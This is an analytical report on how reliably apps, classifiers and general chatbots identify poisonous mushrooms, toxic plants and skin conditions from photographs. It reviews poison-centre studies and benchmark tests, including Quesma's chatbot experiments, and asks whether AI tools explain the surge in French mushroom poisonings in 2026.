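An app that fails to recognise a poisonous mushroom may name another poisonous species or give no name, so not every failure is dangerous. The apps failed to identify 56–70% of the poisonous specimens, so they labelled at most that share as edible, and possibly much less. Hodgson and colleagues had nevertheless seen more poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible. They concluded that the apps might become useful but were not yet reliable enough to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

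iNaturalist is the only one of the three for which a comparable in-house score appears above. Its 2024 model averaged 90.7% on the platform's own test, against 35% in the Australian one. The comparison is unfair in some respects, because Hodgson and colleagues tested an earlier model, and iNaturalist's average covers birds, insects and plants as well as fungi. But iNaturalist also tests only on records whose names the community has confirmed, and people who call a poisons centre often have a mushroom that nobody has managed to name.

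### Twelve tools on one set of photographs

The best tools may have improved since then. In a 2026 study in *npj Science of Food*, researchers tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten, and one result identified a mushroom as an apple.

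With a range that wide, an overall accuracy figure for mushroom apps means little, and someone browsing an app store has no easy way to tell which apps are accurate. The top score is also uncertain. On about 100 photographs, a score of 86% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 78% to 92%, and luck probably helped the best of 12 tools tested on a single set.

The reported error rates don't show how many wrong answers identified a poisonous mushroom as edible. The test also used only about two photographs per species, which is too few to establish how reliably any tool recognises a death cap.

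Even a mediocre app may identify mushrooms better than its user. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of laypeople in Germany, participants correctly named an average of two out of 12 local fungi and judged the edibility of 36% correctly. An app that is right half the time would name far more, though this comparison involves different species. But people who can't name a mushroom usually leave it alone, and a wrong name from an app can give them a reason to cook it. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, warns of this false reassurance and adds that it may delay treatment for people who have already eaten a mushroom.

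### Confident answers from a Belgian tool

A small test by the Belgian Poison Centre gives the clearest breakdown of errors. Moens, Van Baelen and colleagues, in *The identification of mushrooms from pictures by mycologists*, used pictures that victims or bystanders had taken in connection with calls to the Belgian centre and several French ones. The pictures showed 162 mushrooms, 63 of them toxic, and a mycologist identified each one from its picture. In October 2020 the researchers then submitted the pictures to the identification tool on waarnemingen.be, a Belgian website for recording wildlife. They counted an answer as reliable only if the tool gave it a certainty of at least 66.7%.

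The tool reached that level of confidence for 13 of the 162 mushrooms and named ten of them correctly. Resizing the pictures to suit the tool raised the number of confident answers to 51.

| Answer after resizing | 63 toxic mushrooms | 99 non-toxic mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 9 | 24 |
| Wrong name, toxic species | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong name, non-toxic species | 8 | 8 |
| No confident name | 45 | 66 |

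Altogether, the tool confidently identified mushrooms as non-toxic species 40 times, and eight of those mushrooms (20%) were toxic. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 9% to 36%.

Moens and colleagues report 27 correct answers (52.9%), but their figures for toxic and non-toxic mushrooms add up to 33 (64.7%), so one of these totals must be a mistake. Their count of dangerous errors is probably right, because it matches the percentage they give beside it.

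Abstention prevented many errors, since the tool gave no confident name for 45 of the toxic mushrooms. However, the researchers chose the 66.7% threshold, and a user might well have accepted a name shown with 50% certainty. The threshold also became less protective after the resizing, which produced 38 more confident answers. Only 17 to 23 of these were right, assuming that the first 13 answers stayed the same. The tool's displayed certainty therefore depended partly on the size of the picture.

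The mycologist worked from the same photographs as the tool, so mistakes that both made would go undetected. The study may also have left out some mushrooms that were impossible to identify from a picture.

### Edible and toxic plants

Plant apps have scored somewhat higher on average, but they make the same kind of dangerous error. *Plant identification applications do not reliably identify toxic and edible plants* (Long, Townesmith and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 species from the American Midwest that attract foragers or are easy to misidentify. Five are edible, three can be toxic if harvested or prepared wrongly, and eight are toxic. Botanists identified the plants, and the team photographed them at several stages of growth.

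On average, the four apps named the right species 58% of the time and the right genus, a group of closely related species, 76% of the time.

| App | Right genus | Right species |
|---|---|---|
| PictureThis | 96% | 94% |
| Average of the four apps | 76% | 58% |
| PlantSnap | 53% | 34% |

If all four apps received the same number of photographs, the other two, LeafSnap and Pl@ntNet, averaged about 52% for species.

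Five of the 11 toxic or potentially toxic species were each identified as edible by at least one app. This result is hard to convert into a risk for one user. Four apps and 11 species make 44 combinations, and a dangerous error occurred in at least five of them (11%) and at most 20 (45%). The count doesn't show how many photographs each error took, or whether PictureThis made any of the errors. At 94% accuracy, PictureThis would give a wrong name for about one plant in 17.

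The same app can score much lower under a stricter rule. Two toxicologists photographed the leaves, the flowers and the whole of at least ten plants from each of 17 common toxic species, then counted the species that each app identified correctly in every picture. PictureThis had a perfect record for ten species, Pl@ntNet for eight and PlantSnap for one. With 30 pictures per species, an app that was right 98% of the time would have a perfect record for only about 55% of species if its errors were independent (0.98³⁰). PictureThis's ten out of 17, or 59%, therefore doesn't contradict its 94% in the Midwestern study. A perfect record also doesn't prove that an app is safe for that species, since 30 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

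Accuracy also depends on which part of the plant the picture shows. Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023, *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications*) photographed 38 herbaceous species in their natural habitats with an ordinary Samsung phone and ran the unedited pictures through six apps. All six identified flowers better than leaves. Pl@ntNet, the most accurate, was right for 88.2% of flowers and 80.4% of leaves, according to Inverse, so it made about two thirds more errors on leaves. This matters to foragers, who often pick leaves before a plant has flowered. The spring leaves of wild garlic, for instance, resemble those of lily of the valley, which is poisonous.

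Pl@ntNet did well on these Irish plants, but in the Midwest it did far worse than PictureThis. Campbell and colleagues didn't test PictureThis, and the two studies used different species, so neither shows which app is better for a forager elsewhere.

Some evidence is much more favourable. Botany One's *Plant ID Apps Can Match Expert Botanists at Species Recognition* (2024) describes a test by Michael Rzanny and colleagues on 842 plant photographs, in which software reached up to 99% accuracy and came very close to human experts. However, experts had already identified the plants in those photographs, so the pictures probably showed the features needed for identification. The result is good evidence that a classifier can match a botanist on a clear picture, but weaker evidence that it can identify a half-grown leaf that someone is thinking of eating.

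Refusals to answer also complicate these comparisons. Flora Incognita, a German plant app, makes no suggestion when its best score is below 0.2 and more than one when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, a test on plants in Alberta, Canada. The researchers therefore excluded 209 low-scoring images from their accuracy analysis. This is reasonable for measuring wrong answers, because a user would have seen no name for those plants. But the accuracy means little without the share of refusals, as with the unrated lesions in the skin-app studies.

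### What a photograph leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would make some errors, because the photograph doesn't show the feature that separates two species. The mushroom researcher Wang Shouxian gives two examples in a Chinese state television report, 张 (2026), *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*. One deadly species of *Amanita*, the genus that includes the death cap, looks much like a pale, edible mushroom that grows from termite nests. The amanita has a ring around its stem and a cup at its base. The edible species has no ring, and a long root connects it to the underground nest. A photograph from above can hide the ring, and cutting the stem at ground level leaves the cup or root buried. Wang's other example is a poisonous mushroom that closely resembles the edible oyster mushroom but glows at night, which a daytime photograph won't show.

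Spore colour is another useful clue. A cap laid gills-down on paper drops enough spores in several hours to show their colour. Young death caps and edible field mushrooms can look similar from above, but the death cap leaves a white print and the field mushroom a dark brown one. *Risques d’intoxication liés à la consommation de champignons et applications d’identification mycologique* (Hazard, 2023), a French pharmacy thesis, includes a chart for identifying the main genera of gilled mushrooms from their spore prints and a list of characteristic smells. Smell can also separate the field mushroom from the yellow-staining mushroom, a common cause of stomach upsets, which smells of ink or disinfectant.

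Photos often don't show the substrate (what the mushroom grows on), either because it is outside the frame or because somebody picked the mushroom and photographed it at home. For a mushroom that grows on wood, even the type of tree can matter, according to DIYPhotography's *Don’t rely on AI mushroom identifiers, you could die*. In the same article, the botanist Felicity Woodhead says that some poisonous species look almost identical to edible ones, and that experts often need chemical tests to tell them apart.

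Smell and texture never reach the app, as the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times article claims, but substrate and season, which the article also lists, can. A phone has the date and usually the location, and an app can ask about the substrate. Hazard's screenshots of Champignouf, the French app that Hodgson and colleagues tested as Mushroom Identificator, include screens about growth on wood, the underside of the cap and the ring.

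Such questions have so far helped only a little. Adding habitat, month and substrate reduced the Danish network's errors by 15%. That is an average across all species, and the benefit could be much larger for two species that grow on different substrates. The information also came from volunteers who study fungi, whereas a beginner may not know an oak from a beech, or notice that a mushroom in the grass is growing from a buried root.

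Asking for more pictures might be more effective. Hazard photographed mushrooms from above, from the side and from below, and an app could require all three views before giving a name and tell the user to dig up the whole stem. These requirements would exclude many of the pictures in the Belgian study, since people who have already cooked most of a mushroom can't supply the missing views.

### Species missing from the app's list

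A classifier's scores for its listed species must add up to one, so it still scores a mushroom that isn't on the list, usually giving the highest score to the listed species that looks most similar. The app then looks up whether that species is edible. Experts in the Chinese report describe the same two steps and point out that such an app compares a mushroom's appearance with known species but never tests whether it is poisonous. A poisonous mushroom missing from the list can therefore receive the edibility rating of its harmless lookalike.

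The 24-species classifier with 95.55% accuracy is an extreme case because all 24 species are edible. It would label any death cap as an edible mushroom unless the developers added a way to reject unfamiliar objects. The test could not reveal this because it contained only pictures of the 24 species. The researchers wanted to tell edible fungi apart and may never have meant the network for foragers, but an app developer could easily advertise its accuracy.

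Commercial lists are longer but still leave out many species. Picek and colleagues found apps that covered 210, 530 and 900 species, but could not find out how many Picture Mushroom covered. Volunteers have recorded about 8,300 species of fungi in Denmark alone, and the benchmark built from their records includes 1,604. In China, about 4,000 species of large fungi have been recorded, according to the mushroom researcher Liu Yu, and roughly 400 to 600 of them are poisonous. An app with 210 species could cover at most about half of those poisonous species, even if it listed no others.

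Most species missing from an app's list are rare, so they make up a much smaller share of the photographs than of the species. Their effect on safety depends on what share of the poisonous mushrooms people photograph belong to listed species. If 80% do, and the app correctly names 90% of those, it correctly names 72% overall, but its accuracy would be 90% on a test limited to listed species.

Being on the list doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network also learns how common each species was in its training set. When two species look alike, it will lean towards the one with more training photographs. Picek and colleagues describe a correction that multiplies each score by a ratio and then rescales the results to add up to one:

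corrected score ∝ original score × (share of the species in use / share of the species in training).

Suppose an edible species has ten times as many training photographs as its poisonous lookalike, and the network gives them scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for an unclear picture. If the two are equally common where the user is standing, the correction divides each score by the species' relative number of training photographs, giving 0.08 and 0.2. The poisonous species then has a probability of 71%, so the app's first answer changes from edible to poisonous. On a test set in which every species was equally common, this correction raised one network's accuracy from 48.8% to 52.6%. But a developer can apply it only with a reasonable estimate of how common each species is where people use the app.

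Researchers have begun to test recognition of rare species directly. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes a competition to identify rare fungi from a handful of training examples per species, using images and data about the find and its surroundings. Better methods for this would let developers add poisonous species that few people have photographed. An app would still need to abstain when it is shown a species that nobody has added.

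### Whether poison-centre samples are too hard

Poisons centres hear about mushrooms that people ate after an app misidentified them, but rarely about those that an app correctly identified as deadly and the user left in the wood. Defenders of the apps can fairly object that testing an app only on specimens from poisoning cases biases the results against it.

Suppose that Picture Mushroom recognises 80% of poisonous mushrooms in ordinary use. For this effect alone to lower its score to the 44% that Hodgson and colleagues measured, the app would have to have already misidentified roughly 45% of the poisonous specimens for the people who ate them (0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44). That seems unlikely, because many exposures don't involve an app. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, nearly half of the Victorian centre's mushroom calls in 2025 involved children under five, who may eat any mushroom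 they find on the lawn. Some calls must follow an app's mistake, but probably too few to explain most of the gap.

The objection applies more strongly to the pictures. Callers often have only a bitten cap or kitchen scraps left to photograph, and the Sentinel-Times reports that accuracy drops sharply when a mushroom is partly hidden, badly lit, cleaned for cooking or still at the button stage. Someone who photographs a fresh, whole mushroom before picking it should get better answers, but we don't know how much better because none of these tests compared the same species in both kinds of picture.

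Some experienced foragers think the apps are already good, but they take better pictures than beginners and can spot an absurd answer. Merriwether, who writes about foraging, argues that mushrooms should be easier for an app than plants, because a plant changes from seedling to maturity and insects and weather damage it, while a mushroom is a short-lived fruiting body and varies less. This may be true of fully grown specimens, but a death cap starts out enclosed in a white skin that hides its cap and gills.

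Tests outside poisons centres can have the opposite bias, because testers tend to pick species they know. In *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps*, Common (2026) suspects that his earlier comparison of eight plant apps was too generous, because most of the species were easy to recognise. His new test uses ten familiar British fungi. Most people photograph familiar species, so such a test may be a fair guide to everyday accuracy, but it can't measure how an app handles a rare poisonous species.

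Poison-centre samples clearly exaggerate the danger of an individual answer because so many of the mushrooms in them are toxic. In the Belgian study, 39% were. The tool confidently gave a non-toxic name to 8 of the 63 toxic mushrooms (12.7%) and to 32 of the 99 others (32.3%). If those rates held where only 10% of the mushrooms people photographed were toxic, the share of mushrooms confidently given a non-toxic name that were actually toxic would fall from 20% to about 4%, which is still roughly one in 24.

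## General chatbots asked to identify a photograph

Most of the mushroom and plant apps described above pick from a fixed list of names, which a general chatbot doesn't have. It turns the picture into numbers that a language model processes together with the user's question, then writes an answer piece by piece. The answer can contain several candidates, a warning, a request for another photograph, a refusal to name anything, or a species that doesn't exist. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested four small models of this kind, which can run without an internet connection, and 5.9–9.6% of their open answers were well-formed names of nonexistent species. The larger models behind popular chatbots probably invent fewer.

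In September 2026, the software company Quesma published two experiments with those larger models. Both used photographs from FungiTastic, the Danish benchmark labelled mostly by supervised community vote. In the first experiment the models could return only names, and in the second they could answer as they would in a chat.

### Five Latin names and nothing else

Quesma started from the official list of mushrooms that may be sold in Poland and Wikipedia's list of deadly species. FungiTastic has photographs of 55 of them, 36 edible and 19 poisonous. The yellow knight was on both lists because some countries treat it as edible and others as deadly. Quesma counted it as poisonous. For most species, Quesma used 20 photographs, for a total of 1,040. The prompt asked for the Latin names of the five most likely species, most likely first, and no other text.

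The first column of scores is top-1 accuracy and the second is top-5 accuracy.

| Model | Cost of the run | First name right | Right name among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.15 | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $18.94 | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $12.88 | 51% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.24 | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $8.00 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.27 | 42% | 61% |
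| GPT-5.6 Terra | $4.82 | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1.53 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.78 | 30% | 49% |

With 1,040 photographs, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Gemini's lead is therefore real, but the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. Telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark didn't help.

Quesma also counted how often a model misidentified a poisonous mushroom as an edible species. The rate was about 12% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate models at the time, and over a third for Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra joined the comparison later and have no published rate for this format. The Belgian wildlife tool had a similar rate, but it gave no confident name for most of the toxic mushrooms, whereas the chatbots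 had little opportunity to abstain. One model, Muse Spark 1.2, had a rate of dangerous errors that looked low only because it often declined to guess anyway.

The errors were spread very unevenly. The rates below must combine several models, because a single model's rate on 20 photographs would be a multiple of 5%.

| Species shown | Named correctly | Given an edible species' name | A typical edible answer |
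|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 49% | The miller |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 32% | Fairy ring champignon |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | Brown birch bolete |

The models were less accurate on the hornbeam bolete than on the fool's funnel, but most of their mistakes on the bolete would have been harmless to someone who ate it. About half of their answers for the fool's funnel could have led someone to eat it and end up in hospital.

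### The same mushrooms and an ordinary question

For the second experiment, Quesma showed each of nine models 360 photographs of the 19 poisonous species and asked what mushroom each one was. Of the 3,240 answers, only one, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, named an edible species with no warning. Two answers from Claude Fable 5.1 about the chestnut dapperling and two from Claude Sonnet 5 about the yellow knight came close. They expressed some caution about the identification but apparently didn't clearly advise against eating the mushroom. Gemini's one answer without a warning in 360 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% for that model.

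Quesma also recorded how often each model's replies included a request for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, a spore print or a description of the habitat.

| Model | Right species | Asked for more when right | Asked for more when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
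| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

Letting the models answer at length didn't make them better at naming mushrooms. Most scored about the same as before, and three got worse. Quesma reports that GPT-6 Astra fell from 54% to 32%, but 54% is also its score on all 1,040 photographs, including edible species. Quesma's starting figures for the other two models that got worse are lower than their overall scores, so they probably cover only the poisonous species. If Astra's starting figure includes edible species, the size of its fall is uncertain.

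Free answers are also harder to score. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) found that half of the models tested did better when describing the image freely than when choosing from a list. Earlier work had found free answers worse, but it searched the text for the exact class name. Kisel instead matched each description to the class closest in meaning. Some of Astra's fall may likewise come from answers that stopped at a genus or listed several candidates.

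The test couldn't show whether the models' warnings distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, because every photograph showed a poisonous species. A model that attached the same warning to every mushroom would have scored perfectly. Its warnings would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%, so they wouldn't help a user tell a death cap from a chanterelle. The requests for evidence are more informative, because all nine models made them more often when they were wrong.

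### A brown roll-rim called shiitake

One photograph Quesma displays shows a brown roll-rim, a deadly species, with a cracked brown cap. Five of the eight answers shown were shiitake, two were the scaly sawgill, which is edible when young, and one was the shaggy parasol, which many people eat. All eight put an edible species first, which is a dangerous error by the rule of the first experiment.

Seven of the eight answers also included a warning not to eat the mushroom based on the photograph. One short answer gave shiitake as a tentative identification, with a warning against eating it and questions about the region and whether the mushroom had grown on wood or in soil. The question about wood or soil was useful because shiitake grows on wood and the brown roll-rim usually grows from the ground.

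The answer without a warning explained away the same clue with the claim that shiitake, which grows on wood, sometimes fruits from buried wood and so appears to grow from soil. It also listed the cap's strongly inrolled edge as evidence for shiitake, although the brown roll-rim is named for that edge. A beginner would probably find this answer more convincing than the short one because it goes through the cap, gills, edge and stem in turn.

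An answer can also include a general warning and still give poor advice. Another photograph showed a death cap from above, and most of the answers suggested a brittlegill, a genus with many edible species. At least two recommended nibbling a piece and spitting it out to see whether it tasted peppery. Foragers use that test, but only once they are sure the mushroom is a brittlegill. These answers also warned against eating the mushroom, so they would pass an evaluation that only counted warnings.

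### Accuracy and caution rank the models differently

Gemini 3.8 Flash named twice as many of the poisonous mushrooms correctly as GPT-6 Astra did. Quesma nevertheless calls Astra the wiser model because it was more reliable when it didn't ask for more evidence. If "wrong" in the table covers every answer without the right species, 64 of every 100 Gemini answers would be right and 36 wrong. Gemini would give 44 of the right answers and seven of the wrong ones without asking for more evidence, so a user who took the lack of a request as a sign of certainty would be misled about one time in seven. Astra would give only about four answers in 100 without a request, and all of them would be right.

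By the same calculation, Astra's caution would leave the user without a settled answer 96 times in 100. Its requests for extra photographs are worth the trouble only if they lead to better answers, which Quesma didn't test. Otherwise they amount to refusals, which are safe but may send an impatient user to an app that answers more readily.

Species accuracy captures none of this, because it depends only on the name. In one answer about the fool's funnel, the chatbot listed that species first, then two edible lookalikes, and advised treating the mushrooms as poisonous because the deadly candidate fitted so well. If the mushrooms had been one of the edible species, the answer would have counted as an error, though the advice would still have been sensible. Picek and colleagues give FungiTastic a scoring rule with a separate penalty for calling a poisonous mushroom edible. That rule distinguishes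 the fool's funnel from the hornbeam bolete, but a rule based on names would still score all eight answers about the brown roll-rim the same.

Which ranking matters therefore depends on what the user sees. A developer who builds an identification app on one of these models can ask it for only a name, as Quesma did in the first experiment, and the answer will not include warnings. Quesma argues that the developer then has to supply them.

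### How far the mushroom results carry

Quesma picked the displayed answers by hand, so the roll-rim and death cap examples show what can happen but not how often. The totals for 3,240 answers are better evidence of frequency, but they come from a single question. People who have just picked mushrooms tend to ask a different question, whether the mushrooms are safe to eat.

长江日报's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026) describes a family of three in China who picked mushrooms resembling the edible termite-nest species, then cooked and ate them after an AI tool said they were "non-toxic". The nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure and spent eight days in intensive care before recovering. 张 describes what is probably the same case, a family of three poisoned in Guizhou in July 2026. Neither report names the tool or gives its full answer, so the tool may have been a specialised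 app, and it may have shown a warning that the family ignored.

Fact-checkers in Hangzhou looked into a similar case, of a man in intensive care with kidney failure. 杭州辟谣's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) describes how they gave one mushroom photograph to several AI tools. Some called it poisonous, some gave only a genus and some explained how to identify it, but all added safety advice. The article also describes a case in which an AI tool helped. A woman in Hong Kong found an unfamiliar crab in a cooked dish, learned from the tool that it was highly poisonous, and threw the dish away. The safety advice in the fact-checkers' test agrees with Quesma's finding that warnings are common, but it leaves open whether users heed them.

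The test photographs may also have been in the models' training data. Picek and colleagues published FungiTastic openly, and the Danish records behind it are also public. Splitting FungiTastic by year doesn't rule this out, because chatbot makers may have collected web data after the 2023 photographs went online. A model that had memorised some of the pictures with their names would score higher on this test than on new photographs. The models named the fatal dapperling correctly only 5% of the time, so they can't have memorised the whole set, but their scores for well-known species could still be inflated. Quesma has since published its photo list and every model's answers, which makes the check useful to others but the photographs less suitable for testing future models.

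All the test photographs had confirmed names, and harder pictures would probably lower the scores. The small models in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* scored 9.6 to 26.6 percentage points lower on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras than on clean iNaturalist photographs. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since September, which may do better.

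### Psoriasis under studio conditions

Chatbots have scored highest on skin photographs taken by professionals. *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis* (Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues, 2026) used 303 photographs from a Budapest university clinic, 163 of psoriasis and 140 of conditions that resemble it, such as eczema and ringworm. A clinical photographer took them all with a good camera, under controlled light and from a fixed range of distances. The researchers asked each chatbot for the most likely diagnosis.

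| Chatbot | Accuracy | Sensitivity for psoriasis | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.1% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 37.8% | 89.3% |

The high scores are more likely to reflect an easy test than memorised images, because the clinic keeps these photographs private. Three dermatologists who looked at the same photographs all matched the clinic's diagnosis every time, so the set contained hardly any ambiguous cases. The scoring was also lenient, because a chatbot only had to say correctly whether each photograph showed psoriasis. Seven of the photographs showed mycosis fungoides, a cancer of the immune system that appears in the skin. A chatbot that called it eczema would have got full credit for ruling out psoriasis.

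Boostani and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to patients' own photographs, which vary in light, focus and framing. They see the chatbots as an aid for family doctors and advise patients not to use them alone.

The same model can score very differently on another set of images. ChatGPT-4o scored 90.1% here, but when Shah and Agarwal tested it on 102 biopsied lesions, it named the right condition for 25 of them. It recognised 30 of the 51 cancers as malignant (59%) and 41 of the 51 harmless lesions as benign (80%). The three paid skin apps in the study all recognised fewer of the cancers. Shah and Agarwal then gave a customised version of ChatGPT another 554 labelled images, but it did no better. They suggest that the set was too small. The customising tool may also have stored the images for reference without changing the network's weights.

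### Photographs taken by patients

The closest thing to a test on users' own pictures uses SCIN, a public collection of 5,033 cases that people contributed in 2023 after seeing advertisements beside their web searches. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) compared three inexpensive models with the dermatologists who had labelled the cases. They removed one dermatologist at a time and measured how well that dermatologist, and each model, agreed with the other two dermatologists.

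The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the joint first choice of two dermatologists with its own first choice in 29.1% of comparisons, while the remaining dermatologist did so in 28.6%. On the loosest measure, which counts any overlap between the lists of diagnoses as a match, the model scored 68.4% and the dermatologist 74.4%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because no biopsy confirmed the diagnoses. On these pictures, at least, a cheap chatbot disagreed with dermatologists about as much as they disagreed with one another.

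That comparison used only 78 cases. Dolphin and Knowles began with 716 that three dermatologists had reviewed, but all three had judged the photographs usable in only 318. They excluded another 240 because the public data didn't show which dermatologist had given which diagnosis. This second cut left harder cases than average, which probably lowered everyone's scores. The first cut removed more than half of the cases people had sent in, so even this test is weak evidence of how well chatbots would do with a blurred picture of a shoulder blade.

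Dolphin and Knowles also asked the models to rate their confidence from one to five. The average for the first diagnosis was just over four, and it hardly changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard. When Gemini 3 Flash gave a five, at least one dermatologist had listed its diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. A rule that sends people to a doctor only when the chatbot's confidence rating is low would miss many difficult cases. Requests for evidence from Quesma's newer models were a more useful signal, but those were different models tested on mushrooms, and nobody has compared the two signals on the same photographs.

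Poor photography may not be the main problem. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on three public collections and on a Yale hospital service's photographs, which outsiders can't download. They counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the model's first three.

| Photographs | GPT-4.1, right diagnosis in the first three |
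|---|---|
| SCIN (taken by users) | 48.6% |
| DermNet (online atlas) | 42.3% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (online atlases) | 32.4% |
| Hospital cases, photographs alone | 24.7% |
| Hospital cases with the referring doctor's note | 38.9% |

Scores were highest on the users' own photographs and lowest on the hospital's, although dermatology staff had taken some of the hospital photographs. The mix of diseases probably explains much of the gap. About 44% of the hospital cases were severe, compared with under 20% in the public sets, and many were complicated drug reactions. Memorised public images could also explain part of the gap, and the study can't separate the two effects. GPT-4.1 recognised only 36% of the severe hospital cases as severe from the photographs alone.

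Notes that suggested no diagnosis raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.5% to 32.2% but made about a third of its correct answers wrong. (The paper describes this as a share of all cases, but its accuracy figures are consistent only if it is a share of the cases the model first got right.) Notes that did suggest a diagnosis raised the score to 46.6% but made 23% of the correct answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues worry that a model that relies on a doctor's mistaken guess may repeat it. A forager who uploads a picture and asks whether it shows oyster mushrooms is also giving the model a guess, one based on less training.

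## The French mushroom season of 2026

Poisons centres record people who have fallen ill, so their records should measure harm more directly than tests of apps and chatbots, which start from photographs. In autumn 2026, French doctors and journalists used such records to argue that AI was causing a wave of mushroom poisonings. There were many poisonings, but the evidence that AI caused them is weak.

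### A near-tripling in Nouvelle-Aquitaine

The poisons centre in Bordeaux recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, in south-western France, in October 2026, up from 74 in October 2025 (Leduc, 2026, *Cueillette de champignons*). The article's headline blames AI, and Leduc writes that careless use of digital tools is directly implicated in the increase. Magali Labadie, who heads the centre, wants foragers to stop using apps to check their harvest.

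ANSES, the French agency for food and health safety, counted nearly 500 mushroom poisonings nationally in September and more than 200 in early October, according to *Mushroom picking* (2026) on the government information site Service-Public. The broadcaster RTL added the two counts together in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) and warned people in the headline not to ask ChatGPT whether their harvest is edible.

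Leduc bases the case against AI on the increase itself and on the 2026 test of 12 identification tools, in which even the best was wrong almost one time in seven. The tools do make mistakes, but the test can't show that people in Nouvelle-Aquitaine ate something because a tool misidentified it. Labadie's view deserves more weight, since her staff talk to the people who fall ill, but Leduc doesn't say how many of the 211 had used an app.

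Official statements are more cautious. Service-Public reports that apps contributed to the confusion between species "in some cases". The health ministry said much the same about the 2020 season in its reply to Ledoux's parliamentary question, *Intoxications suite à la cueillette des champignons* (2021). The ministry had advised against the apps since 2019 and refused to vet them, because vetting would give them official credibility that none of them deserved.

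Journalists were also blaming apps a year earlier. In *Hausse des intoxications avec les champignons*, published in September 2025, Coucke-Haddad linked many confusions between species to recognition apps but noted other explanations. Yet the following month, October 2025, is the one with fewer poisonings in Leduc's comparison. If apps were already misleading foragers in 2025, they can explain the increase only if many more people relied on them in 2026 or if their answers got much worse. Greater reliance is plausible, given how quickly chatbots have spread, but worse answers are unlikely.

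### Earlier seasons

French poisons centres recorded 10,625 mushroom poisonings between 2010 and 2017, about 1,300 a year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plus de 1 000 personnes intoxiquées aux champignons chaque année en métropole*. The numbers vary widely by year and month. The table combines figures from ANSES's *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023) and Food Safety News' *Severe cases prompt French wild mushroom warning* (2024) and *Hundreds poisoned by mushrooms in France* (2025), and adds the September 2026 count. Severe cases include deaths, and a dash means there is no figure.

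| Season | September | October | July to December | Severe cases | People known to have used an app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 493 | 529 | 1,386 | 41 | – |
| 2018 | 221 | 293 | 1,125 | 24 | – |
| 2019 | 124 | 1,157 | 2,025 | 27 | – |
| 2020 | 195 | 764 | 1,365 | 34 | – |
| 2021 | 132 | 603 | 1,340 | 41 | 6 |
| 2022 | 380 | 1,018 | 1,923 | 37 | 30 |
| 2023 | – | – | 1,482 | 23 | 13 |
| 2024 | – | 715 | 1,363 | 41 | – |
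| 2026 | nearly 500 | – | – | – | – |

The national count for October almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2019, so a near-tripling in one region is not unusual in itself. September 2026 was busier than the year before. In 2025, the centres took from 1 July until early autumn to record about 500 cases, according to ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025). But September 2017 was just as busy as September 2026, and that was two years before the ministry first warned against the apps.

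Early October 2026 was not exceptional either. In 2022, the centres recorded 222 cases in the week of 3–9 October. The pace in 2026 was about the same if the "more than 200" cases all fell in the first week of the month, and about half that if they were spread over two weeks.

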